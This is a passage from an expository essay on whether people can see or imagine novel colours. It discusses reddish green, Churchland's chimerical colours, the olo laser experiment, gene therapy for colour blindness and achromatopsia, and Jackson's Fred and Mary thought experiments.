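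To explain how the mixture could arise, Billock and colleagues proposed that red and green normally exclude each other because groups of cells in the cortex compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red unit receives an input of 10 and a green unit an input of 8. Each unit's activity grows while its input exceeds the two units' combined activity, and shrinks when its input is lower. Once the combined activity passes 8, the green unit's activity shrinks to zero while the red unit's grows to 10. If the competition stops, each unit responds only to its own input, so the red unit settles at 10 and the green unit at 8. In their model, activity also spreads across the faded border, as red and green ink would mix in a long pipe between two tanks, and this produces the gradient.

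The full model fits older measurements of how red and green cancel, but Billock and colleagues had adjusted it to fit those measurements, which came from two observers. The researchers also did not know what would switch the competition off. The model makes reddish green easier to reconcile with what is known about opponent colours, but the evidence that anyone saw it is still observers' own reports.

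### Whether the mixture was new

Hsieh and Tse objected that verbal reports could not rule out that observers had seen an ordinary colour. According to Macpherson, they used no eye tracker but had people stare steadily at a red and green display until the border faded. The participants then adjusted a second patch, visible at the same time, to match the filled-in colour, and they chose a brown. Hsieh and Tse suspected that Crane and Piantanida's observers had also seen something brownish, or something yellowish when the stripes were blue and yellow.

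Macpherson replies that Hsieh and Tse used neither an eye tracker nor equally bright colours, so they may not have produced the same effect. She accepts that part of their worry remains, because Billock and colleagues never asked their observers to try to match the colours they saw. Even so, she considers the evidence for reddish green and bluish yellow fairly substantial.

That seems slightly generous. *Perceiving Opponent Hues in Color Induction Displays* (2016) points out that holding an image still on the retina limits the number of subjects, and that these studies produced only verbal descriptions. Many of Billock's observers reported mixtures only after several trials. They may have been learning to see something new, or become more willing to describe an unstable display as both red and green. But professional vision scientists are unlikely to mistake an ordinary brown for a colour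 as obviously red and green as purple is red and blue. The missing experiment would combine the eye tracker and equal brightness with a patch that the observer could adjust to any ordinary colour. If she rejected every setting as a match, the result would resemble cDa29's rejection of every Rayleigh match.

Newall has suggested that people can see bluish yellow without any apparatus. Macpherson reports Newall's unpublished work on painted skies, such as the one in Turner's *Dido Building Carthage* (1815), which seem to fade from blue to yellow without passing through green. Newall asks viewers how far up the yellow extends and how far down the blue does. If the two areas overlap, he says, the viewer is seeing bluish yellow there, although the paint is pale grey. Macpherson finds this plausible. But a viewer may see a trace of yellow in the grey strip when she looks for yellow, and then a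 trace of blue when she looks for blue, without ever seeing both at once.

If reddish green does occur, it is new mainly because it combines red and green, though it may also need an additional dimension in colour space. Macpherson writes that in all the studies she cites, participants said they could not imagine the colours beforehand but could afterwards. Billock and colleagues report only that two observers remarked independently, after the experiments, that they could now imagine reddish green and yellowish blue. It seems nobody had asked these two to try imagining the colours beforehand.

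If the observers remember correctly, knowing red, green and the rule for combining them was not enough to imagine reddish green. Hume's golden pavements are easier to picture because the gold supplies the colour and the pavement supplies the shape, whereas red and green both have to colour the same spot. The difficulty may be limited to opposed hues, or it may also arise for someone who has seen pure red and pure yellow but never orange. The observers' later success fits Hume's copy principle very well, since they gained the idea after they had the impression.

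It fits some other theories less well. In *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience*, Macpherson (2003) uses reddish green to argue against the view that what an experience is like consists entirely in the physical property it represents. Nothing looks reddish green to ordinary viewers in ordinary conditions, so it is hard to say which property the experience could represent. Yet having the experience apparently taught two people what the colour looks like, which thinking about it had not done.

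### Afterimages outside colour space

The philosopher Paul Churchland described another group of unfamiliar colours, which he called chimerical colours, by working out where they would lie in colour space. They depend on afterimages, such as the patch of colour people see on a grey wall after staring at something yellow.

His reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose lightness runs from 0 for black to 10 for white, and a second scale measures how yellow or blue a surface looks, with negative numbers for blue. A black surface is normally at 0 on both scales. After a person stares at yellow for a while, her visual system responds less to yellow, and everything she looks at briefly shifts towards blue by, say, 3 units. A mid-grey surface then looks like an ordinary greyish blue, with a lightness of 5 and a colour of −3. A black surface shifts to a lightness of 0 and a colour of −3,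 which is blue but as dark as black. No ordinary surface has this combination. Churchland called such colours stygian.

The same shift can push an already vivid colour past its usual limit. If someone stares at blue-green and then looks at the most vivid orange available, the orange afterimage adds to the surface's own orange. Churchland told his readers to expect a "hyperbolic" orange, more intensely orange than any surface. His third kind of colour is as light as white but coloured, and seems to glow. Macpherson is unsure whether to count this kind as new, since a coloured lamp can look much the same.

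Churchland published his predictions in 2005, but others had suggested the method earlier. According to Macpherson, Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson did so in 1957, and the philosopher Mark Johnston gave a recipe for seeing supersaturated red in 2004. His recipe required about twenty minutes of bright green light in an otherwise dark room.

Johnston's recipe relies on the textbook claim that staring at green leaves a red afterimage. Observers have reported since at least 1907 that the opposite of red is closer to blue-green, and green tends to leave a magenta afterimage. The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti concludes that supersaturated red is a myth, since the recipe would only place magenta over red. This fits his view that people never experience or imagine a colour they have not met in the world. Macpherson answers that one could stare at blue-green instead, which should leave a red afterimage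 to add to a red surface. Her answer seems right, because Churchland's reasoning does not depend on the textbook pairs, but only on an afterimage that shifts colours in some direction. She also thinks chimerical colours need more experimental work.

Hyperbolic orange is beyond the familiar range of vividness. A person who can rank oranges by vividness knows in which direction to extend the series, and may well be able to picture an orange slightly more vivid than any she has seen. Hume's claim that ideas are fainter than impressions need not prevent this, since a faint image of a vivid colour is different from an image of a pale one. Stygian blue is probably harder to picture, because she would have to continue a series of darkening blues down to black while keeping the blueness that normally disappears on the way.

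Churchland's description therefore helps her more than the name "reddish green" helped Billock's observers. But it does not show that she can picture the colour, because none of the experiments Macpherson discusses recorded what people imagined before they looked.

### A laser aimed at M cones

No natural light, lamp or paint can stimulate M cones alone, because their sensitivity overlaps with that of L and S cones. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by sending light to M cones while avoiding their neighbours.

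The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each subject's retina and identified each cone's type. During the experiment, an infrared imaging system tracked this patch's movements while a scanning laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second to chosen cones. The subject looked at a mark and saw a square, 0.9 degrees across, four degrees to one side of it. The researchers called the intended colour "olo" because the L, M and S signals would ideally be 0, 1 and 0.

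Five people took part. Three were co-authors, and the other two were members of one of the laboratories who did not know the study's purpose. They made 222 colour matches in total, including control trials and matches to many target colours besides olo. In the most informative matches, olo alternated with light of nearly a single wavelength from a tunable laser. The subject could change the laser light's wavelength and brightness and add white to either colour.

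Every subject who made these matches had to add white to olo, and they set the other light to between 501 and 512 nm, in the blue-green part of the spectrum. The match means that olo plus some white equals a single-wavelength light, so olo equals that light minus some white. Single-wavelength lights are at the outer edge of the range of colours that ordinary light can produce, and white is well inside it. Taking white away from a colour on the edge moves it further from white, so olo must lie outside that range. Fong and colleagues call this unequivocal proof, and the argument has the advantage of not requiring exact knowledge of the subject's cone sensitivities.

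The controls support their interpretation. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the square took on the laser's natural colour. Subjects could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but could only guess when the aim was off.

However, the laser light also reached cones other than the M cones. The best fit to the matches suggests that only a third of the light that cones captured went to the intended cone, and the rest went to its neighbours. In one subject, 32 of every 100 cones were M cones. If the stray light spread evenly over all the cones, as the researchers assumed, each L cone received about two-fifths as much light as each M cone. With ordinary illumination, they would receive equal amounts. This difference was enough to take the colour past the natural limit, but the signal was still some way from pure M.

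There is also some doubt about how far past the limit it went. The square was not always uniform, and parts of it could look like the laser's natural colour. The researchers told subjects to match whichever part looked least like that colour, which would favour the most extreme values. The instruction should not affect the finding that the most extreme part needed white.

### Disagreement over calling olo a new colour

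Subjects called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They consistently rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of matching hue. In *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (April 2025), the vision scientist John Mollon praised the technical achievement but denied that olo was a new hue. He described it as a teal, or peacock green, more saturated than the teals people normally see.

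Mollon also doubted that nobody had seen olo before. The laser drives the retina's comparisons of cone signals beyond their usual range. Looking at blue-green light after adapting to its complementary colour might do the same, through much the same mechanism as Churchland's afterimages. Mollon left the question of whether this older method can match olo to be settled by experiment.

Fong and colleagues had already discussed adaptation in their paper. They say that the colours it produces are fleeting and hard to measure precisely, whereas their laser can sustain olo for long enough to match it. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not show that nobody had seen the colour before. They do not claim that olo is a new hue, but describe it as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation. They add only that hue can shift slightly when a colour becomes paler, so undiluted olo may not have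 exactly the hue of the light that matched it.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what "new" should mean. According to nss magazine, Ren Ng, a co-author and subject, compared seeing olo with seeing red for the first time after a lifetime of pastel pinks, which suggests that a change in saturation alone can be striking. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the team can fairly claim a novel colour, but says that the brain fits the unusual signal into its ordinary frame of reference and produces a kind of green. Olo is novel in Macpherson's broad sense, but it is not a novel hue in Newall's sense, because adding white to it produces a familiar blue-green.

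The artist Stuart Semple soon offered a paint that he said reproduced olo, at £10,000 a jar or £29.99 for artists, according to The Guardian's *British artist claims he has created paint in 'new' colour* (2025). A paint may be a very vivid blue-green, but it cannot match olo under ordinary viewing because the light it reflects reaches all the cones.

Ng also gave a rare account of what someone expected before seeing a new colour. He told PsyPost that he had guessed an M-only colour might be the "greenest green you never saw", and that its blue-green hue surprised him. He seems to have wrongly predicted which hue an unfamiliar pattern of cone signals would produce, but this does not show that he could not have imagined olo.

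That prediction is difficult even for specialists. *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* describes an earlier experiment on two subjects, both of them authors, in which the colour of a tiny flash aimed at an M cone depended partly on nearby S cones. If someone had told Ng that olo was a teal more saturated than any he had seen, he could have started from a familiar teal and tried to imagine a more saturated one. Someone trying to picture hyperbolic orange has the same kind of help. A fair test would give people the description of olo, ask them to picture the colour, then show them several laser-produced squares of different saturation and ask which one they had expected.

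### A fourth signal for a trichromat

Olo uses the three signals a trichromat already has, but Fong and colleagues suggest that the same equipment might add a fourth. The experimenters would choose some of a person's cones, perhaps a fraction of her L cones, and set the light delivered to each one so that it responded as if it contained a different pigment. They would have to specify a fourth value for each point in the image, because ordinary colour video stores only three.

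Fong and colleagues propose this experiment but do not report having tried it. The present system covers a small square away from the centre of gaze, and the person has to keep her eyes fixed on a mark. The researchers estimate that covering an area two degrees across that she could look at freely would require controlling 40,000 cones with ten million pulses a second, about a hundred times the present rate.

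Changing the cones' signals would not immediately change the number of colour dimensions. At first, her brain would presumably go on treating the chosen cones as L cones, and she might see ordinary colours with an odd mottling. She would need to learn to treat their signals as a separate source of information about the whole surface. Spotting a difference would not be enough to show that she had learned this, because she could be detecting it from the mottling alone.

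A well-chosen sensitivity for the fourth cone could make this learning easier. In simulations from *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, four-dimensional colour vision emerged more readily with a pigeon's fourth cone than with a human one. The pigeon's cone is most sensitive at 506 nm, well away from the M and L peaks at 530 and 560 nm, while the human one peaks between them, at 545 nm. A woman with a hybrid gene is limited to the pigment she inherited, but experimenters could use a laser to imitate the pigeon's cone.

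If the experiment worked, the subject would know the trichromat's colours from long experience and could say whether the additional ones looked like finer shades or a new hue. She could also record beforehand what she expected to see. In Live Science's *Scientists hijacked the human eye*, James Fong said that a colour-blind person might be able to learn from the same kind of stimulation. Gene therapy has already given adult squirrel monkeys a third cone type, but Fong and colleagues point out that experiments on monkeys could not reveal what the new colours looked like.

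## Animals and people who lacked a colour dimension, and those who gained one

Nobody has yet reported using a laser to give a trichromat a fourth cone signal, but researchers have given an additional pigment or working cones to animals and people who lacked them. The human cases are especially useful for studying imagination, because these people have grown up hearing others talk about the colour dimension they lack. If treatment supplies it, they can say whether it looks the way they expected.

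### What people learn from colour words

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) asked people to judge how similar colours were, either from samples or from names alone. With samples, people with red–green colour blindness judged reds and greens to be much more alike than other people did. With names alone, their judgements came much closer to the ordinary colour circle. Totally blind people could judge only the names, and their judgements reproduced part of the same circle.

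Blind people also understand a good deal about how colour works. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

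This knowledge can be pictured as a square with red, yellow, green and blue at its corners, in that order, where closer colours are more similar. Turning the square or flipping it over gives eight arrangements with the same similarities, so someone who knew only the similarities could not work out which corner was red. A person blind from birth would also have no experience of colour to assign to any corner.

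A red–green dichromat who sees yellow and blue is better placed to work out where red belongs. If the four hues are the corners of a square, he can identify the yellow and blue corners, which leaves two possible arrangements of red and green. Real colours are less symmetrical than a square, so facts about lightness and saturation might tell him which arrangement is right. He would then know exactly where red belongs in relation to the colours he can see. But red lies off the line that runs from yellow through grey to blue, and mixing those colours in his imagination produces only other colours on that line.

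### What dichromats see

This comparison assumes that a red–green dichromat sees the same yellow and blue as other people. Most researchers accept some version of this view. Byrne and Hilbert call it the reduction view because it holds that the dichromat sees a reduced range of ordinary colours. In their own version, the dichromat sees only unspecific yellowish and bluish colours. Newall objects that bluishness can occur without any other hue, as in a pale blue or a piece of blue glass, so the dichromat could be seeing ordinary blues and yellows.

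The philosopher P. M. S. Hacker proposed that rubies, emeralds and clouds all look the same unfamiliar hue, "gred", to a red–green dichromat. Byrne and Hilbert reply that a dichromat confuses some reds with some greens and greys, but this does not mean that all red, green and grey things look alike to him. Their reply seems right, because a bluish green and a yellowish red, for example, still differ in the one chromatic dimension he has.

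The philosopher Justin Broackes doubts that colour-blind people miss as much as the reduction view implies. According to Newall, Broackes shows that many of them see red and green vividly when they look carefully, over time and in context. Most of these people may be anomalous trichromats, who have three working cone types, but Broackes argues that even true dichromats could get more information from their eyes than a single glance provides.

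An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a dichromat has M cones but no L cones, and his M cones are half as sensitive to red light as to green. One surface reflects 20% of green light and 80% of red light, and another reflects 55% and 10%. Under a lamp that emits one unit of each light, both surfaces give an M signal of 0.6. His S cones barely respond to either light, so the surfaces look the same. If the lamp's red light doubles, the signals become 1.0 and 0.65. He could work out which surface is red by watching how they change with the lighting.

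Newall notes that it is unclear whether dichromats' visual systems do this, and whether doing it would make anything look red. If so, some dichromats have already seen red and cannot be used to test whether a person can imagine red without having seen it. Asking dichromats what they can picture would not help much, because a man who calls fire engines red may be naming a dark yellow he has learned to associate with them. People who have never had working cones of any type are better subjects for this test.

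### Mice and monkeys with an added pigment

In 2007, Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported on mice that carried the human gene for L pigment. A female with the human gene on one X chromosome and the ordinary mouse gene on the other has both pigments in separate cones, just as a woman with a hybrid gene does. Some of these females learned to tell apart long-wavelength lights that ordinary mice confuse. Newall quotes Jacobs and colleagues' suggestion that red–green vision could have begun to evolve in the same way. A new pigment would have been useful at once, and brains could have become better at using it over many generations.

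Two years later, Katherine Mancuso and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry an L pigment gene into the retinas of two adult male squirrel monkeys, Dalton and Sam. Males of this species are dichromats. The monkeys had learned to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones, but could not find it when it was certain colours. About five months after the injections, the new cones became functional and the monkeys began to pass red–green tests. Jay Neitz, one of the lead researchers, told a reporter that it was as if they "woke up and saw these new colours".

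A monkey could pass some of these tests without gaining a dimension. Every dichromat sees some hue as grey. If the retina added together the signals from the new and old cones, the monkey would still be a dichromat, but a different hue would look grey. It would pass tests with colours it used to miss and fail with others. *Plasticity in perception*, a review of how colour vision adjusts, reports that the treated monkeys told colours apart as trichromats do, which rules out this possibility as long as the tests covered enough hues.

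The monkeys' success is also limited evidence about brains in general. About two-thirds of female squirrel monkeys are naturally trichromatic, so the males may inherit a visual system already prepared for a third cone type. *Plasticity in perception* does not settle how far the new signals used existing pathways. The result in mice is more surprising, since no mouse naturally has both pigments on its X chromosomes.

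An additional cone type does not necessarily bring a new dimension of colour. Most women with a fourth cone type seem not to gain one, and *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* treats this as a central caution for anyone hoping to expand colour vision. The distance between the pigments' peaks may explain part of the difference, since the human M and L peaks are more than twice as far apart as cDa29's L′ and L peaks.

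A response in the retina is weaker evidence still, because it could exist without the animal being able to tell red from green. Gerbils naturally lack L pigment. In *Preclinical evaluation of ADVM-062, a novel intravitreal gene therapy vector* (Hanna, Nieves and colleagues, 2023), a single injection of a virus carrying the human gene for it made their retinas respond to long-wavelength light. This is a useful step towards treating people who lack both M and L pigments.

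Even a perfect score would not show what the colours looked like to a monkey. If Dalton could use a third independent signal across all colours, the argument from dimension suggests that his experience also gained a dimension, though not necessarily one running from red to green. *Plasticity in perception* treats the effect of an added receptor on colour experience as unknown, and Newall says that his case for the adaptability of the visual system does not depend on the monkeys' seeing red or green.

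The monkeys might also lack colour categories. Davies (2018), in *Colour vision and seeing colours*, argues that two viewers could tell apart exactly the same surfaces even if only one of them saw the surfaces as belonging to groups such as reds and greens. He cites patients with optic aphasia for colours, who tell colours apart normally but have great difficulty sorting them into categories. Similarly, Dalton might tell each red sample from each green one without seeing what the reds have in common. Training monkeys to sort colours into groups might provide some evidence about this.

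A person with red–green colour blindness could tell us more about gaining a colour dimension than Dalton and Sam could, but nobody has yet repeated the treatment successfully in people. *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, reports that there is still no effective treatment for the condition. Some coloured glasses increase the contrast between reds and greens for anomalous trichromats. In one study that *Plasticity in perception* cites, wearers reported stronger contrasts after a few days, even with the glasses off. These wearers already had the red–green dimension, and the glasses seem to have increased the differences between colours along it.

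### People whose cones began to work

Gene therapy has given some people cone signals they never had before. About one person in 30,000 is born with achromatopsia, in which none of the cones work. The cones are usually present, but a faulty gene, most often CNGA3 or CNGB3, stops them from signalling. People with the condition see only with their rods, which are all of one type, so they see the world in shades of grey. They also have blurred vision and find daylight uncomfortable.

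The treatment uses a virus to deliver a working copy of the gene beneath the retina, usually in one eye. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested four children aged 10 to 15 before treatment and 6 to 14 months after it. They used pairs of colours that produced the same signal in the rods but different signals in the L and M cones. Such pairs are metamers for someone who sees only with rods, so a patient whose cones still did not work should see no pattern in them.

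Two of the four children improved greatly, but only in the treated eye. One had needed a contrast of 0.46 to find a square on the screen. After treatment, the child needed only 0.16, the lowest level in the test, which is also how people with ordinary sight score. Brain scans of the two children showed that signals from their cones now formed a map of the visual field in visual cortex, in roughly the same places as the map from their rods. The other two children had no such map, and their ability to find the square hardly changed.

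Farahbakhsh and colleagues showed that two children had begun to use a new signal, but the test measured sensitivity to contrast, not hue. The children might have seen the square as a different colour, or only as a lighter grey than its background.

Larger trials have been less encouraging about colour. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, another 2024 review, describes a trial of 23 people with faults in CNGB3. Six showed a positive response in colour vision, while 21 gave positive results in questionnaires about daily life. The questionnaire results may partly reflect reduced discomfort in daylight, and may also reflect hope, since patients know they have been treated. *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* finds no consistent sign that the treatment worked in that trial.

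### A red that glows

The best descriptions of what the new signal looks like come from patients in Jerusalem. One noticed no improvement for several months after treatment, then sent the neuroscientist Ayelet McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers. DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* reports that the patient wrote that it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was. Another patient told McKyton that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension". Eyes On Eyecare's *Gene therapy may restore cone function in color blindness* (2023) also reports that patients say red shines.

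Standard clinical tests had found no colour vision in these patients. In *Cortical visual mapping following ocular gene augmentation therapy for achromatopsia* (2021), McKyton, Averbukh and colleagues reported that two treated adults could newly detect red but were no better than before at arranging colours in order. For *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023), McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues designed tests around what the patients said, and compared the treated and untreated eyes of three adults and a seven-year-old child.

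| Task | Result with the treated eye |
|---|---|
| Judge how light different colours look | Red looked no lighter than before to the adults, but lighter to the child |
| Find a coloured stripe among greys of different intensities | All four found red; one also found yellow, and one found both yellow and cyan |
| Find a red circle among grey circles | Slow, and slower when there were more circles |

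The patients could not find the coloured stripe with their untreated eyes. This result makes it unlikely that they had merely learned to notice small differences in brightness, and it does not depend on how they described red.

The difference between rod and cone signals may explain why red stood out. Suppose a grey surface gives equal signals in rods and cones, 10 and 10 for a dark grey or 20 and 20 for a lighter one. Rods respond weakly to long wavelengths, so a red surface might give 10 in the rods and 30 in the cones. The untreated eye provides only the rod signal of 10, so the red looks exactly like the dark grey. The treated eye provides both signals, and no grey produces 10 and 30 together. If the brain kept the two signals separate, red would lie outside the patient's familiar series of greys, much as cDa29's orange light lay outside the series of red–green mixtures.

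The adults apparently did not see a difference in lightness, since in the first task red looked as dark to them as it had before. A dark surface that also glows is hard to place on a scale from black to white. These reports are probably the closest evidence there is that a tetrachromat's new dimension might look like gloss or glow instead of hue.

But the patients may have said "glowing" because they had no better word. All their lives, they had only needed to describe what they saw in shades of grey. Jackson (2023), a news report on the study, mentions that they struggled to find words for red. The new signal might also have made red areas look faintly unsteady or sharper at the edges, since cones respond faster than rods and the patients' eyes make constant involuntary movements. An unsteady patch could easily look as if it were glowing.

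Whatever the patients saw, it was much less striking than ordinary red. People with ordinary colour vision see a red circle among grey ones at once, however many there are. The patients took longer as the number of circles grew, which suggests that they had to search. McKyton also told DeMarco that it was not yet known whether the patients could tell one colour from another, as well as red from grey. Finding both a red stripe and a yellow stripe among greys does not settle this, because both might look like the same glow.

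The improvement may have been limited because too few cones started working, as cones gradually die in people with achromatopsia. ScienceAlert mentions that active rods may have interfered with the new cone signals. The adult brain may also be poor at using these signals. McKyton and colleagues (2021) found no response to colour in the colour-selective areas of the two adults' brains, even a year after treatment. *Visual Tract Integrity Before and After Gene Therapy in Congenital Achromatopsia* (2025) rules out another explanation, that the nerve fibres carrying visual signals had broken down.

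Earlier treatment may help, and DeMarco presents the child's result as a sign of this, but it is only one child, and the patient who found the most colours was an adult. Newer evidence from children is more promising for cone signals. In *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16. Most gained clear cone signals in visual cortex and could see patterns that had been invisible to them. Two of these patients took several colour tests, including one based on Rayleigh matches, and differed in both what they recovered and what they experienced. The paper is a conference abstract that does not describe these experiences, so the accounts of glowing red remain the most informative.

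### Whether anyone had imagined it

There appears to be no record of what any of these patients expected, before treatment, red to look like. SciTechDaily quotes a participant in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' study who found it "quite difficult to imagine" how a big improvement in vision would affect their life, but the remark was not about colour.

The message about the bedspread provides a little more evidence. The woman had presumably heard the word "red" all her life and knew of many red things. If she had pictured red correctly and was now seeing it, she might have been expected to recognise it, yet she had to ask what colour it was. She was a little like Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows all about colour but has never seen any.

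But she may never have tried to picture red. It is also far from clear that she saw what other people see when they look at red flowers. If ordinary red does not glow in this way, even a perfect mental image of it would not have prepared her for what she saw. The question would then be whether she could have imagined her own new experience, not someone else's.

That might have been easier in one respect, because she already knew what dark greys looked like and had probably seen lamps and other glowing things. Someone could have told her that red would look as dark as before but seem to glow. This describes the new quality in terms of familiar ones, as Churchland's description of a blue as dark as black does, and she might have pictured something close to it. But if "glowing" was only the nearest word for a difference unlike any she had seen, the description would have led her to picture a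 faintly lit grey.

Because surgeons treated only one eye, she can also compare how the same flowers look through each eye, without relying on her memory of how they looked before the operation. A tetrachromat cannot do this because both her eyes are tetrachromatic. An interviewer could ask whether the two views differ in brightness, movement, depth or something else. Her answers would still not show what she expected to see before the operation. Researchers could learn about such expectations only by asking patients who have not yet been treated.

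The cases do support the more modest conclusion that people may be unable to imagine some qualities because of limits in their sense organs. This patient had the same language before treatment as afterwards, and presumably the same powers of reasoning, but after treatment some of her cones began to signal. If she could not have pictured the glow before, the obstacle was in her eyes, and a working gene was enough to remove at least part of it. Her earlier failure to picture it would not have been evidence about what people in general can experience or understand.

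The obstacle may lie in the brain as well as the eyes, and it may not always be removable. If the adult brain has lost some of its ability to use new cone signals, a patient treated at forty may never see colours that she could have seen if treated at four. The treatment works by giving her the experience, so it fits Hume's remark that restoring a missing sense would bring its ideas with it. It provides no evidence that she could have formed those ideas before her cones worked.

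## Fred, Mary and the imagining of an unseen colour

To study whether people can imagine a colour they have never seen, researchers could ask colour-blind people, before any treatment, what they expect red to look like. Philosophers have mostly used two imaginary people. Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes Fred, who sees a colour that nobody else can see, and Mary, who has learned the science of colour vision without seeing any colours. Jackson was arguing about whether physical science can describe everything, but his cases are just as useful for asking what a person could picture if she had every kind of help except seeing the colour.

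### Jackson's two cases

Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two roughly equal groups, although they all look the same red to everyone else. If someone blindfolds him while shuffling the tomatoes, he then sorts them into the same two groups again. He calls the two colours red1 and red2, but only to fit in with other people's vocabulary. To him they are two separate colours, as different as yellow and blue. Jackson stipulates this difference, but nobody knows how different the lights in the odd-one-out test looked to cDa29.

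Jackson then supposes that scientists learn every physical fact about Fred, including how his eyes and brain respond to light and how he behaves. He thinks they still would not know what the extra colour looks like. He also imagines that Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. Jackson says people would be excited because they would at last find out what Fred had been trying to tell them. If so, they had not known everything about him before.

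Mary makes the same point with familiar colours. She has to study the world from a black and white room, through a black and white television, and she learns all the physical facts about what happens when people see tomatoes or the sky. It seems obvious to Jackson that she will learn something when she finally sees colours. He concludes that physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical information, leaves something out. (He later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* no longer holds that Mary learns anything new about how things are.)

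Jackson points out that this argument is not directly about imagination. He contrasts it with an argument by Thomas Nagel, who claimed in 1974 that people cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat. Jackson takes Nagel to be asking how far someone can extrapolate from familiar experiences to unfamiliar ones. A person who knows some shades of blue can work out what others would look like, but bats may be too unlike us for their experiences to be worked out this way. Jackson thinks this does not threaten physicalism, because physicalism makes no special claims about how well people imagine things. His own objection to physicalism is that, if it were true, anyone with all the physical information about Fred would know what his colour was like without needing to imagine it.

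A person could accept physicalism and still think Mary cannot picture red, because human imagination is too weak to turn her knowledge into an image. If Mary did manage to picture red by extraordinary effort, Jackson could reply that her textbooks had not told her what it looked like.

Jackson needs Mary to see hues for the first time when she leaves the black and white room, but the room would not ensure this. Evan Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, points out that Mary would see colours when she rubbed her eyes, in afterimages and in dreams. If her ability to see hues had instead withered from disuse, she would still see none when she left. Thompson instead supposes that Mary has been completely colour-blind from birth, or has lost the ability to see hues and all memory of them. Someone then takes her out of the room while she is unconscious, and an operation enables her to see hues.

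The repair matters for the question about imagination because if Mary had once seen a reddish patch when she rubbed her eyes, she could picture red by remembering it. Dreams are a more awkward example, because someone who dreamed in colour without having seen any would be an exception to Hume's copy principle. Thompson gives no evidence that this would happen.

The repaired Mary resembles the real patients who gained cone signals through gene therapy. But her case is harder to interpret than that of Jackson's Mary, who has normal eyes and a normal brain and lacks only the experience of colour. If a woman who has been colour-blind from birth cannot picture red, the reason might be that she has never experienced colour, or that her brain never developed the means to produce colour images.

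### What a complete account of Fred would include

Fred's case differs from both versions of Mary's because his colour is new to everyone. Thompson also argues that the colour cannot be a missing shade. An ordinary viewer needs at most finer discrimination to see Hume's missing blue, not another dimension of colour vision. Fred's colour vision compares to ours as ours does to a red–green dichromat's, so Thompson takes him to be a tetrachromat and red2 to be a novel hue.

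Fred therefore sees many additional colours, not just one. Like other hues, red2 would come in paler, darker and more vivid versions. Thompson notes that Fred might have a missing shade of his own among them. Presumably he could supply it much as Hume's man supplies the blue, using the versions of red2 on either side. Nobody else could do this, however good their imagination, because nobody else has seen those versions.

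The familiar hues form a closed circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, and Thompson argues that their colour space has no room for another elementary hue. But a quality with no place in any colour space would not be a hue. He concludes that red2 belongs to a larger colour space that contains the familiar one, and that a gradual series of colours leads from some familiar hue to the new one. He adds that red2 probably has an opposite, as red has green, and that Fred sees hues that look like mixtures of three others. This is more doubtful, because it depends on opposition being essential to hues, which Thompson is not sure of.

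Jackson says little about what "all the physical information" about Fred would contain, so Thompson tries to fill in the details. Fred could tell us that one of his new hues seems warm and light and appears to advance, as red and yellow do, while the other seems cool and dark and appears to recede. He could describe the moods he associates with them. Experiments could establish how many just noticeable steps separate red2 from red, and how vivid it can get. Physiologists might find a fourth pigment and trace its signal to a new opponent channel. The tomatoes might differ in how much near-ultraviolet light they reflect.

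Thompson then asks what this account would leave out. He suspects that people who feel sure something is missing think of each colour as having a simple quality of its own, independent of its relations to other colours. He thinks the example of red2 undermines this idea, because he could make sense of a novel hue only by describing how it would relate to others.

This does not seem to follow. The relations may be essential to red2 without being all there is to it, just as a red–green dichromat can know where red belongs without being able to picture it. Thompson accepts that this is true of colour-blind people today. But he says nobody knows what a completed science would include, so Jackson's claim that it would not reveal the colour is only a guess. That is fair, but the claim that it would reveal the colour is also a guess. Thompson also allows that people who already had all the physical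 information might still, in a sense, learn something if they acquired Fred's kind of vision.

A completed science might also include instructions for producing the experience, perhaps by stimulating the brain. Someone who followed them would find out what red2 looked like by having the experience, not just by reading the instructions. The information would help her imagine red2 only if it let her picture the colour without any such treatment. Thompson's account gives her a very detailed description of what to imagine, but no way to start imagining it.

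### The case for a strict limit

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, explains why information might not help. He agrees with Jackson that lessons in physics and physiology will not teach anyone what it is like to taste Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. But he denies that people who taste it gain a special kind of information. He thinks they gain the ability to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

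Lewis illustrates this with a machine that stores information and reasons with it. The machine also makes a template of any pattern it encounters, which it uses to recognise that pattern later. It may be unable to make a template from a description. If so, a full description of a new pattern would give it all the information about the pattern, but it still could not recognise it. When it encounters the pattern, it makes a template and gains the ability to recognise it. Lewis suggests that people might be rather like this machine.

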